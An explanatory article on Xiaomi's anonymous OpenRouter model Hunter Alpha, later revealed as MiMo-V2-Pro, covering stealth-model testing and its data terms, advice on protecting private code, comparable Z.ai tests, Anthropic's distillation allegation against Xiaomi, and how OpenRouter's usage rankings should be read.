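# Hunter Alpha: the anonymous OpenRouter model that Xiaomi revealed as MiMo-V2-Pro in March 2026

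## What happened between March 11 and March 19, 2026

Hunter Alpha was the code name of an AI model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi offered free and anonymously to the public for a week in March 2026. The model appeared on March 11 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models through one interface and publishes usage rankings. Developers adopted it quickly, and many believed it was the next model from DeepSeek, a better-known Chinese AI company. On March 18, Xiaomi's AI team, MiMo, said that Hunter Alpha was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro and launched the finished model with two companion models.

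Hunter Alpha was what is usually called a stealth model, which the public can use under a code name while its developer stays unnamed. Anyone deciding that week whether to rely on it had little information beyond the code name, a two-sentence description and the model's output.

### The listing and its vocabulary

OpenRouter's listing page, *Hunter Alpha* (2026), described the model as intended for "agentic use", with one trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens.

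Parameters are the values inside a model that training adjusts, and they determine how the model processes language. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Models read and write in tokens, and developers charge for use by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one request. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words, enough for several long books or a large amount of code.

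Developers mostly use models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a model and get text back. OpenRouter offers many models through a single API, so developers can try an unknown one with very little effort.

An agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps, with less human supervision than a chatbot needs. An agent framework is the software that supplies the tools and keeps the steps going. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, was spreading fast in China in March 2026 among "users of all stripes", according to a Reuters story that the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried after the reveal. OpenRouter's description of Hunter Alpha mentioned OpenClaw, so people could tell who the model was meant for before they knew who had made it.

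### Xiaomi, DeepSeek and the wait for V4

Beijing-based Xiaomi is the world's third-largest smartphone manufacturer and, more recently, a maker of electric cars. It came late to language models. Its MiMo team released its first, a small model with 7 billion parameters, in April 2025 and the much larger MiMo-V2-Flash that December. Even after the Hunter Alpha episode, *DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6T-A49B) and Flash (284B-A13B), Base and Instruct*, from the newsletter AINews, described Xiaomi's models as "a lesser known family".

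Luo Fuli leads the MiMo team. She studied at Peking University and worked at Alibaba's research institute, the DAMO Academy. She then worked at DeepSeek and at High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, according to TMTPost's *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025), which translates High-Flyer's Chinese name literally as "Phantom Quant". She moved to Xiaomi in late 2025 and made her first public appearance for the company on December 17, when she presented MiMo-V2-Flash. The Chinese press had begun calling her a prodigy. Peking University (2026) quoted her reply, "I'm not a genius," in a profile that January.

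DeepSeek had become famous a year earlier, when its low-cost models V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) set off a worldwide sell-off in technology shares as investors asked whether American companies needed to spend billions of dollars on computing power. By March 2026, people had been waiting more than a year for the next major version, V4. Chinese outlets expected it as early as April, while The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice* cited reports that the model's growing size had delayed it. Hunter Alpha, an anonymous and apparently Chinese model with a trillion parameters, therefore appeared when many developers were watching for one from DeepSeek. V4 came out in late April, two days after Xiaomi's next series, MiMo-V2.5, by AINews' count.

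### From the listing to the launch

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on Wednesday, March 11, free to use and with no developer named. OpenRouter later labelled it a stealth model. A second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, was also available on the platform that week but drew much less press attention. Hunter Alpha's usage grew through the week, and Xiaomi says it topped OpenRouter's daily chart on several days.

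The first big news report, Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026), came out on March 18, a week after the listing, when the maker was still unknown. Reuters had asked DeepSeek and OpenRouter who made the model, but neither replied. The chatbot did not name its developer either. Reuters found engineers who thought the model might be DeepSeek's V4 and one, Umur Ozkul, who thought it probably was not. The report did not mention Xiaomi.

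Xiaomi identified Hunter Alpha as its own in its launch announcement the same day. It presented MiMo-V2-Pro as the "brain" for agent systems, meaning that the model plans a task and calls the tools while a framework such as OpenClaw does the clicking and file handling. Xiaomi also launched MiMo-V2-Omni, which takes in text, images, video and audio, and MiMo-V2-TTS, which turns text into speech. Kilo, a coding-tool company that took part in the launch, told its customers that Healer Alpha had been MiMo-V2-Omni. OpenRouter put a notice on the old Hunter Alpha page directing visitors to the official release.

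### Why some accounts give March 18 and others March 19

The most obvious explanation is the time difference. In mid-March, Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York and fifteen ahead of California, so until noon on Thursday in Beijing, it is still Wednesday in both places.

The time difference between Beijing and the United States can explain the conflicting dates in coverage of Luo Fuli's X post about the launch. Reuters dated the post to Thursday, March 19. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK's version of the Reuters story, *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026), is time-stamped 12:45 that afternoon, so Luo had posted by then. *Xiaomi stuns with new MiMo-V2-Pro LLM* (Franzen, 2026), a March 18 article on the American technology site VentureBeat, quotes the same post and says that Xiaomi released the model "today". Unless VentureBeat added the quotation later, Luo posted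 when it was already Thursday in Beijing and still Wednesday in the United States.

The twelve-hour time difference does not explain why Xiaomi itself uses both dates, since it wrote both of its changelogs in the same country. Its changelog for developers, *Model Release* (Xiaomi, 2026), lists all three models under March 18. Its changelog for MiMo Studio, the website where people can chat with the models, lists the addition of MiMo-V2-Pro and MiMo-V2-Omni under March 19 (Xiaomi, 2026).

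The two logs very probably record separate events, the opening of the API and the arrival of the models on the website. Xiaomi dates the release of MiMo-V2-Flash to December 16, 2025, and the MiMo Studio log dates the site's opening with that model to December 17. For the MiMo-V2.5 series, the dates are April 23 and April 24, 2026. In both cases, as with the March release, the chat site followed the developer release by a day.

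Most of the remaining evidence suggests that the reveal and the developer release happened on March 18. Reuters says the MiMo team made its statement on Wednesday. OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* (2026), the platform's page for the finished model, gives March 18 as the release date. The Taiwanese site KOCPC embedded the MiMo team's launch post from X, which is stamped March 18 without a time zone. Xiaomi's announcement places the Hunter Alpha listing "one week ago", and March 11 is exactly one week before March 18.

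The hour of the statement is missing. If Reuters used Asian dates throughout, as its "Thursday" for Luo's post implies, the team spoke before midnight in Beijing and the reveal happened on March 18 everywhere. A launch late on Wednesday evening, with Luo's post and the chat site following after midnight, would fit every date above. But Reuters may have mixed time zones, in which case the statement could have come in the early hours of March 19, Beijing time. Dating the whole launch to March 19 is wrong by a few hours at most.

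### Luo Fuli's "quiet ambush"

Luo called the launch "a quiet ambush", though she said the team had not planned it as one. She said the shift from chat to agents had come so quickly that "even we barely believed it." When people asked how Xiaomi could move so quickly, she answered that she had seen it first-hand while building DeepSeek's R1.

She used the phrase "shift from chat to agents" to describe a change in what people want a model for. A chat model answers a question and leaves the user to judge the answer, while an agent has to finish a job that may take dozens of tool calls, and an early error can spoil everything after it. Xiaomi drew the same contrast in its developer documentation, which described MiMo-V2-Pro as no longer limited to answering questions or producing polished demonstrations.

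Luo's remark that nobody planned the ambush was about its timing, since somebody at Xiaomi obviously chose to list the model anonymously. According to VentureBeat, she said the team had settled the main design decisions months in advance, and these turned out to be an advantage when the industry moved to agents sooner than expected.

Xiaomi's earlier releases partly support the team leader's flattering launch-day account. MiMo-V2-Flash already had the same basic design in December 2025. The team had also spent at least two months before Hunter Alpha appeared working on agents, the use that its listing advertised. According to Xiaomi's changelog, an update on January 12 adapted MiMo-V2-Flash to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By Xiaomi's own figures, the success rate of the model's tool calls rose from 44% in the original version to 64% in January and 97% in the February 4 version.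 The dates don't show how much of this work was foresight and how much was a quick response to the popularity of tools like OpenClaw.

In the same post, Luo promised that Xiaomi would open-source a variant of the new models "when the models are stable enough to deserve it," effectively admitting that they were not yet stable enough. Xiaomi did not publish MiMo-V2-Pro's parameters at launch. The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* reported that the company later opened the successor series instead, under a license that permits commercial use.

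### The test build and the finished model

Xiaomi described Hunter Alpha as an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro and never said the two were identical. Its announcement called Hunter Alpha "an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro". The developer documentation called it an "early anonymous version", and OpenRouter's notice called it an "early testing version". Other accounts left out this distinction. Kilo told its users that "Hunter Alpha is MiMo-V2-Pro", and The Decoder wrote that MiMo-V2-Pro itself had been on OpenRouter under a code name.

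Xiaomi wrote that after "a week of continuous iteration and optimization", the model had improved significantly in long-context capability and in stability when working as an agent. This means the finished model should make better use of very long inputs and break down less often during long tasks. Xiaomi gave no numbers to support either claim and did not list the changes.

The main specifications stayed at a trillion parameters and a million tokens of context. Nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in a week, so the two builds almost certainly share most of their training and differ in its last stages or in the software that runs the model. It is also unclear from the announcement whether Xiaomi updated the build offered as Hunter Alpha during the test. If it did, developers who tried the model on different days may have used different builds.

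Someone who had used Hunter Alpha could not assume that MiMo-V2-Pro would perform the same way. A failure on a very long document during the test week might have been fixed by the launch. A good result was encouraging but no guarantee, because further training that improves a model in one respect can make it worse in another.

Xiaomi did not consistently distinguish Hunter Alpha from the finished MiMo-V2-Pro. It reported that early users had found the model better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most situations, but noted that this feedback came from an early version and was "not the final performance". A few lines later, it said that coding tools had sent Hunter Alpha the most requests and took this as confirmation of MiMo-V2-Pro's "high usability and reliability". It did not repeat the caveat there, although those developers were using the test build for free. In the developer documentation,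 the image accompanying the finished model's agent benchmark rankings also includes an entry for Hunter Alpha.

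## How an anonymous test on OpenRouter works and what users give in return

Anonymous testing of unreleased models predates Hunter Alpha. In April 2024, LMSYS, a group that let the public compare chatbots online, invited developers to test unreleased models there under anonymized names (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenRouter adopted the idea a year later with a model it called Quasar Alpha. OpenRouter users pay nothing for these "stealth" models, and in exchange the developer receives their prompts and the model's responses.

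### From endpoint to reveal

The developer runs the model and gives OpenRouter an endpoint, the network address to which software sends its requests. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) sets out the rest of the arrangement and calls the unnamed developer the "Stealth Provider". It is the fullest account of what each side gets, but OpenRouter last updated it on September 14, 2026, so its wording may not have applied to Hunter Alpha in March. According to the *Change record* (2026) of ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, OpenRouter's general terms of service first mentioned the stealth agreement in a version effective July 6.

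Before an anonymous model goes live on OpenRouter, someone has to hide the details that would identify its developer. *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), a blog post by the coding-tool company Roo Code, describes how OpenRouter's staff did this for a trial that OpenAI had proposed in 2025. They had about 24 hours to rewrite error messages and message identifiers, which follow a different pattern at each AI company. They could not disguise everything, and they expected experts to recognize the model from details such as how it splits text into tokens, but they only needed to keep the secret for a two-week trial.

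OpenRouter then lists the model under a code name and offers it for free. Hunter Alpha's identifier was "openrouter/hunter-alpha", with OpenRouter's name where the developer's usually goes, so a hurried reader could have mistaken it for OpenRouter's own model. OpenRouter now lists newer anonymous models under "stealth" and states on their listings that it routes the requests and did not develop the model.

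OpenRouter forwards each user's request to the anonymous provider and passes the answer back. Under the current agreement, OpenRouter replaces the user's identity with a hashed identifier, a scrambled code that does not reveal the account behind it. It also contractually forbids providers from identifying users.

The developer gets feedback from comments that some users write and from the logs. For Quasar Alpha, OpenRouter opened a thread on the chat service Discord and asked users to post there, according to its *"Stealth" model* (2025). The developer can use the logs to see what people asked for and where the model went wrong. It can then revise the model, as Xiaomi says it did during Hunter Alpha's week on OpenRouter.

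The developer decides when to reveal its identity. OpenRouter may keep a provider's name and origin secret at the provider's request, and the agreement sets no deadline for disclosing them. Either company can also withdraw the model at any time without notice. A team that builds a product on a stealth model could therefore lose access to the model without ever learning who made it.

### What the developer learns, and how far to trust it

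The usual argument for testing anonymously is that people judge the model rather than the brand. The Reuters story in The Standard described seeking "unbiased feedback" as an industry-wide practice. Anonymity had an obvious appeal for Xiaomi, since many developers might not have tried a model that carried its name.

Real agent traffic is probably more useful to the developer than users' opinions. A company can write its own test tasks, but it will struggle to anticipate the half-finished projects, contradictory instructions and broken tools that thousands of strangers bring to a model. Agent work also strains the servers in ways that short chats do not, because each task sends many requests and the later ones can be very long. A free listing brings in that load before paying customers depend on the service. An anonymous test by the Chinese AI company Z.ai in August also served as a demonstration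 of Chinese-made chips, which handled every request, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026).

The feedback is skewed even though users don't know who made the model. A free model attracts people who would not pay for it, and users are more forgiving when they aren't paying. Careful companies don't send confidential work to an unknown provider, so the developer sees plenty of hobby projects and experiments but relatively little work from banks or hospitals. Hunter Alpha's listing also mentioned OpenClaw, which steered users towards the kind of task Xiaomi had been training for.

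Brand still affected reactions to the anonymous model. Some people took it for DeepSeek V4, and some of their enthusiasm or disappointment must have been about DeepSeek.

Logs record activity but not user satisfaction. An agent that repeats a failing command twenty times produces more traffic than one that succeeds at the first attempt. OpenRouter's current agreement also bars users from publishing "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a stealth model. It does not define what is confidential, so a cautious tester might keep a bad result private. It is unclear whether any such rule applied in March.

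### The logging notice

OpenRouter warned users on Hunter Alpha's page that all prompts and completions "are logged by the provider and may be used to improve the model". A prompt is everything the user's software sends to the model, and a completion is everything the model sends back.

The same standard sentence appears in OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha* (2025), the listing for the platform's first stealth model, so it isn't evidence of Xiaomi's particular plans. "Improve" most naturally includes training, but it could equally cover engineers reading transcripts to find bugs. The notice doesn't specify how long the provider keeps the logs or in which country it stores them.

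OpenRouter has since spelled out the terms in an agreement that provides free access to stealth models "in consideration for the provision of your User Content", meaning in exchange for users' data. Users grant OpenRouter a perpetual and irrevocable license to their content. If the listing discloses training, OpenRouter may pass that license on to the provider, which may use the content only to train, evaluate and improve that stealth model. The provider keeps the full text. By using the model, users also affirm that they have every permission needed to share the content.

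### What this means for a team with private code

Suppose a programmer at a small software company had used an agent framework to ask Hunter Alpha why a test was failing. The request would be one harmless sentence, but to answer it the agent would open the test, the code under test, and perhaps a configuration file containing a database password. It would also run a command and read the output. The files, command and output would all become part of the next prompt, and frameworks generally resend earlier steps with each new prompt. With a context window of a million tokens, the log of one long session could include most of the company's code.

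The programmer never chose to upload any of those files, because an agent decides what to read. This is the main difference from logging a chatbot, where the person typing sees what leaves the computer.

A hashed identifier would help very little, because it hides the account but not the company names, authors' email addresses and internal web addresses that source code often contains. The team would also have trouble meeting its own obligations, because it could not tell a client which company had received the client's code, or in which country. Trade-secret law generally protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it is hard to argue that an owner who sent code to an unnamed recipient has done so.

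A company whose rules forbid sending code to Chinese suppliers could have used Hunter Alpha for a week before Xiaomi revealed on March 18 that the model was its own. By then the company could change its passwords, but it had no obvious way to get its code back, and removing the influence of particular text from a trained model is very difficult.

### Checks to make before sending anything

OpenRouter's current documentation gives users more control than the notice on Hunter Alpha's page might suggest. Before trying a stealth model on real work, a team should do the following:

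1. Read the data notice on that model's own listing. Terms differ from one stealth model to the next, and OpenRouter's agreement leaves it to each listing to disclose training.
2. Turn off routing to providers that may train on prompts. OpenRouter has separate settings for free and paid models, so a team that has changed only the paid setting is still exposed on free ones. Developers can also apply a data-policy filter to individual requests.
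3. Deal with retention separately, because a provider can keep prompts without training on them. OpenRouter lets users exclude named providers, and its privacy settings include an option to allow only endpoints with zero data retention. A request containing dummy text will show whether the settings really block the model.
4. Check what OpenRouter itself stores. By default it keeps only metadata such as token counts, apart from some legal and anti-abuse exceptions, according to OpenRouter's page on data collection. Users who let the company use their prompts get a 1% discount, which is poor compensation for private code.
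5. Find out who owns the material. The stealth agreement bars users from submitting health, financial and other sensitive information, and in general from using the models on behalf of a third party. A consultancy working on a client's software should assume that it may not use them.
6. Run the agent in a separate folder or virtual machine that contains only what the test needs, with no passwords or access keys. An open-source project of similar size is usually good enough for judging a coding model.

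The last of these matters most because it still works if the team has misread a policy or the provider ignores one. The settings control where OpenRouter sends a request, but not what the provider does with it.

### Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has run two tests of this kind, one shortly before Hunter Alpha and one five months after. Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter in February 2026, and five days later the company confirmed that it belonged to its GLM-5 system. Pony Alpha was free and reached first place on the platform, according to VPSSOS's *The #1 Model on OpenRouter Came Out of Nowhere*, a web article published before the model's maker was known. The Reuters account does not describe Pony Alpha's logging terms.

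Ox Alpha followed on August 20, with a context window of about a million tokens and a description that again emphasized coding and long agent tasks. According to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026), Z.ai identified itself as the maker on August 26, after outside researchers had already linked the model to the company on technical grounds. Z.ai launched the finished model as GLM-5.3-Flash and published its weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Users could then run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone, an option Xiaomi's users did not have in March.

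| Model | Appeared | Anonymous for | Data terms during the free test | Maker and finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | 5 days | Unclear | Zhipu AI (Z.ai), GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | March 11, 2026 | 7 days | Provider logs everything and may use it to improve the model | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Ox Alpha | August 20, 2026 | 6 days | Provider keeps prompts and completions but does not train on them | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash |

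The three tests lasted about equally long, and each ended with the developer claiming a model that had attracted attention. Ox Alpha differs in its data terms. According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), the provider retained prompts and completions but did not use them for training. OpenRouter's *Stealth* page has nearly the same wording for a later anonymous model, Crouton Alpha, which appeared on November 3. Developers may have concluded that promising not to train on users' data attracts more serious users.

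Two listings don't establish a general practice, however, and OpenRouter's September agreement still provides for stealth models that train on everything they receive. Even with a promise that text is "not used for training," Z.ai still had the text, and the team in the example above would still have given its database password to a provider it couldn't identify.

### Anthropic's accusation against Xiaomi

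In September 2026 the American company Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuses of Claude, that Xiaomi had used its users' conversations for distillation, a use few of them would have expected. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects when a competitor does it covertly and without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. That February, it had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the practice, but not Xiaomi, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

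According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved complete exchanges between its MiMo models and their users, many of whom were working through OpenClaw or OpenCode, a similar tool for programmers. It then replayed the sessions to Claude to get responses to realistic tasks that a later MiMo model could learn from. Anthropic says Xiaomi also had Claude reconstruct the programmers' working environments from the transcripts, tidy up long conversations, invent new ones and grade answers. Xiaomi allegedly wanted the results for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, and for reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and receives a score.

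Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests over 20 days in March and April, sent from more than 1,500 accounts through proxy services that resell access to Claude. In the same report, Anthropic attributed a much larger operation to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

Anthropic found names, contact information and corporate data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of the sessions came through third-party routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic had no indication that the sessions included Americans' data. If this account is right, text that a user sent to MiMo through a routing service then passed through Xiaomi and a proxy reseller before it reached Anthropic. Anthropic says such resellers often keep copies to sell.

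Some of the coverage was imprecise. Anthropic said it had found no sign that Xiaomi served Claude's answers to its users. But The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* described how Moonshot had allegedly passed off Claude's answers to customers as its own model's, then said Anthropic had made "similar allegations" against Xiaomi and others. The French site Goodtech reported the 400,000 requests as 400,000 user sessions, although one agent session can easily produce dozens of requests.

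The Decoder reported the accusation on September 22, when Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models. According to its headline, Anthropic said Claude had helped Xiaomi take the lead among open models. The headline is reproduced in ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026), an AI-written summary of the article. Anthropic's own report is more cautious, referring to training data for "future models" without naming V2.6. The summary also says Anthropic alleged "illegal distillation", but Anthropic's word was "illicit", meaning unauthorized.

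Xiaomi had not formally responded by September 24, two weeks after the accusation, according to Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026).

Anthropic, a competitor of Xiaomi's and the supposed victim, expressed high confidence in its attribution but did not publish the records that would let outsiders check it. Its claim that somebody replayed MiMo sessions to Claude is still fairly strong, because it was well placed to see what arrived at its own servers. Its view of Xiaomi's motives is weaker. Anthropic suggested that Xiaomi "may have" launched MiMo-V2-Pro with a free trial, and then extended it, to collect developers' sessions for replaying. Its evidence is that most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending. That timing is consistent with a plan, but equally consistent with Xiaomi offering the trial to win customers and only later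 noticing how useful the logs were.

This trial was the free period that followed the launch on March 18. Anthropic's account of the Xiaomi case does not mention Hunter Alpha or the anonymous week before the launch, and it does not show whether sessions from that week were among those replayed. The operation probably contributed little to Hunter Alpha itself, since Xiaomi had finished and launched MiMo-V2-Pro before most of the requests reached Claude.

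## Reading the usage figures that put Hunter Alpha first

Hunter Alpha became news largely because it reached the top of OpenRouter's daily usage chart, one of the few public measures of the model that did not come from its anonymous maker. OpenRouter ranks models by the amount of text they process, and a fairly small number of people running agents for free can produce an enormous amount of text, so first place does not necessarily reflect quality.

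### What OpenRouter counts

According to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), the platform adds up each model's prompt and completion tokens for each day in Coordinated Universal Time, which is eight hours behind Beijing. The daily, weekly and monthly lists cover the last one, seven and thirty complete days. A "trending" list ranks models by percentage growth over the previous seven days. OpenRouter leaves out requests that users keep private, and it ranks the free and paid variants of a model separately.

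This explanation dates from September 2026. In March, OpenRouter said only that the rankings were based on "real usage data from millions of users", which a casual reader could have taken to mean something like a poll.

Daily, weekly and cumulative figures can give very different impressions of a new model. A model that launched yesterday can lead the daily list but rank far down the weekly one, because the weekly count includes six days before its launch. A cumulative total never falls, so it can't be used to tell whether people are still using the model.

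Each developer's models have their own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so the same source file may count as more tokens on one model than on another. OpenRouter warns in its documentation that token counts from different providers are not directly comparable.

### Reconciling 160 billion tokens with one trillion

Reuters reported that Hunter Alpha had processed more than 160 billion tokens "as of Sunday", March 15. Xiaomi put total usage at over 1 trillion tokens when it revealed the model on March 18.

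If both figures are running totals, average daily usage rose nearly ninefold, from 32 billion tokens between March 11 and March 15 (160 billion over five days) to 280 billion between March 16 and March 18 (the remaining 840 billion over three days). Press coverage can't explain much of that increase, since the Reuters story appeared only on March 18.

A copy of OpenRouter's Hunter Alpha page saved on March 13 makes the jump look doubtful. It shows one day's usage as 65 billion prompt tokens and 4.02 billion completion tokens, or about 69 billion in total. If 160 billion was the total for all five days, the other four averaged about 23 billion each. Usage would have dropped sharply around that busy day before shooting up on Monday, whereas Xiaomi says it grew steadily. If the copy covers only part of a day, the full day's usage was even higher and the mismatch is greater.

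More likely, 160 billion was the figure for Sunday alone. OpenRouter's model pages show usage per day, and a reporter could easily have mistaken the latest day's number for a total to date. If usage rose by the same amount each day from 69 billion on March 12 to 160 billion on March 15, and kept rising at that rate, the running total would have been about 0.9 trillion at the end of March 17 and would have passed 1 trillion on March 18, as Xiaomi said. The date is the same if the 69 billion figure was for March 13 instead.

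This reconstruction uses two data points and assumes even growth. OpenRouter's page for Hunter Alpha no longer shows its daily usage, but OpenRouter's data service offers daily totals for the top 50 public models back to January 2025, so anyone with an OpenRouter key could probably check the reconstruction.

Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives a much higher figure for Hunter Alpha of 500 billion tokens a day within a week. The same post lists a price of $0.30 per million tokens, although the model was free at the time, so its numbers deserve little trust.

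### When Hunter Alpha led, and who sent the traffic

Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha topped the daily chart "for multiple days" but didn't give the dates or the margin. Its rivals' usage narrows down the dates. In a ranking stored on March 27, the top non-Xiaomi model was Step 3.5 Flash, a free model from the Chinese company StepFun, with 1.53 trillion tokens in a week. That was a 10% change from the week before, roughly March 13 to March 19, so Step 3.5 Flash averaged between 200 and 240 billion tokens a day while Hunter Alpha was online.

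Hunter Alpha would have needed about that much to finish first. On either reading of the Reuters figure, it is unlikely to have reached that level before Monday, March 16. Its days in first place were probably among the last three before or during the reveal, and its lead may have been only a few tens of billions of tokens. An earlier day in first place is possible because averages don't show when usage drops on quiet weekends.

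Xiaomi said coding tools sent Hunter Alpha the most requests. Reuters said the traffic came from software development tools and agent frameworks such as OpenClaw. Neither gave a breakdown by application.

OpenRouter's figures for the whole platform show how concentrated such traffic can be. In a copy stored on March 23, OpenRouter credited OpenClaw with 4.97 trillion tokens in a week across all models, compared with 592 billion for Claude Code and 309 billion for the coding agent Cline. These lists cover only applications that agree to tracking. OpenClaw still sent more tokens in that week than any single model received in the week to late March, so a model could rank first with almost all of its usage coming from OpenClaw users.

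### How one agent outweighs hundreds of chat users

About 94% of the tokens in Hunter Alpha's one surviving daily count, or 65 billion, were input. Agent frameworks resend the earlier steps of a task with each new prompt, so this figure includes far more than what people typed. Codesota (2026), a site that analyzes OpenRouter's data, gives this resending as the reason agent work uses so much input.

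Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten unrelated questions a day. Each question takes 200 tokens and each answer 400, so the daily total is 6,000.

A programmer then asks an agent to fix one bug, which takes 50 steps. The first prompt contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, half of them written by the model and half returned by the tools. The prompts alone add up to

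50 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 3,450,000 tokens.

Adding the model's 50,000 tokens of output brings the total to 3.5 million, the same number that 583 of the chat users produce in a day. The task involved only about 120,000 tokens of distinct text, but OpenRouter's method would count that text about 29 times on average.

The total also grows faster than the number of steps. A weaker model that needed 100 steps to fix the same bug would process 12 million tokens, more than three times as many, and the extra tokens would move it up the chart. Users may abandon a model that wastes their time, but they have less reason to do so while the tokens are free.

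Ranking by requests instead of tokens gives considerably different results. In late October 2026, by OpenRouter's count, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash was ninth in the weekly token ranking, but Xiaomi was not among the nine developers with the most requests. The French company Mistral was among them, although it had no model in the token top ten.

### What happened when Xiaomi began charging

Hunter Alpha was free throughout its anonymous week, so its usage figures can't show how many people would have paid for it. MiMo-V2-Pro is a better test because Xiaomi first gave it away in selected agent frameworks and then charged for it.

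Usage from the giveaway counted towards OpenRouter's chart. Xiaomi told OpenClaw users to get a key from OpenRouter and select MiMo-V2-Pro there, while developers who called Xiaomi's API directly had to pay. Xiaomi (2026) later extended the offer from one week to two, until noon Beijing time on April 2, and cited the model's first place in OpenRouter's daily, weekly and trending lists as a sign of its popularity.

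| Seven-day period | Terms in the partner frameworks | MiMo-V2-Pro tokens | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| To about March 26 | Free | 3.28 trillion | 1 |
| To about March 31 | Free | 4.39 trillion | 1 |
| To about April 7 | Free until April 2 | 1.76 trillion | 2 |
| April 13–19 | Free offer over | 1.15 trillion | 4 |

The week to April 7 still included more than a day of free use. Coinlive reported the figure for April 13–19 as a 90% rise on the week before, which implies about 0.6 trillion tokens for April 6–12, 86% below the peak.

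The applications' totals fit this explanation. Between the figures OpenRouter published around April 1 and April 8, OpenClaw's traffic fell from 894 billion to 613 billion tokens, Kilo Code's from 312 billion to 186 billion, and Cline's from 126 billion to 52 billion. All three had taken part in Xiaomi's offer. Claude Code had not, and its traffic rose from 125 billion to 223 billion tokens. These totals cover every model the applications used, so other changes that week could have contributed.

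One such change was the arrival of another free model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. It came first in OpenRouter's April 8 ranking with 6.27 trillion tokens, well above MiMo-V2-Pro's best week. Some of Xiaomi's users may have left because of the price and others to try the new model, but free access was probably a large part of the attraction in both cases.

Without the free offer, MiMo-V2-Pro still ranked fourth, with 1.15 trillion tokens in a week. That is a strong result for a team that had released its first model only a year earlier, and it is better evidence that developers found the model useful than Hunter Alpha's first place was.

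Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, reported MiMo-V2-Pro as the most-used model for its launch week, March 16–22, although it had been available for only part of that week. Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026) explains that the ranking came after "deduplicating the Xiaomi test version and the official version". If this meant adding the two together, Hunter Alpha's usage in its last days contributed to MiMo-V2-Pro's first place. Lv's "total usage" of 7.359 trillion tokens is the combined figure for the five Chinese models in the top nine, not the total for the platform or for MiMo-V2-Pro.

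### Why "most used" does not mean "best"

OpenRouter now cautions that its rankings "measure adoption, not quality." Its September 2026 page also lists the ten models with the highest scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an independent testing firm computes from several benchmarks. None of them was among the ten most used models that week. Most of the popular models were smaller or cheaper, with labels such as "Flash" or "(free)" in their names.

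That is a sensible choice for many users. An agent that renames files or summarizes emails does not need the strongest model available, and the costs add up for a developer who runs it all day. High usage can therefore show that a model is good enough for its price, but a free model does not have to be very good to meet that standard.

Ranking companies by spending changes the order again. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) estimated spending by multiplying each company's tokens by its average price over four weeks ending in mid-April. Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens and an estimated 46.3% of the spending, while Xiaomi had 13.0% of the tokens and 9.0% of the spending. Xiaomi's real share of spending was probably lower, since this method assigns a price to tokens that users got for free. Codesota concludes that usage follows price more than quality, but concedes that its data can't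 show whether developers are choosing efficiently or just choosing cheap models.

Curiosity also inflated Hunter Alpha's numbers by an unknown amount. Developers who suspected it was DeepSeek V4 had a reason to try it. A token total doesn't separate people who ran one experiment from those who moved their daily work to the model, and a week is too short to tell them apart.

Most of the world's AI use happens outside OpenRouter. OpenRouter was processing more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to the venture capital firm a16z, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October of that year. OpenRouter's rankings exclude usage by companies that buy directly from model developers and by people who use those developers' own chatbots. OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to compare models and switch between them, so a new free model is likely to do better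 there than in the market as a whole.

### MiMo-V2.5 in July 2026

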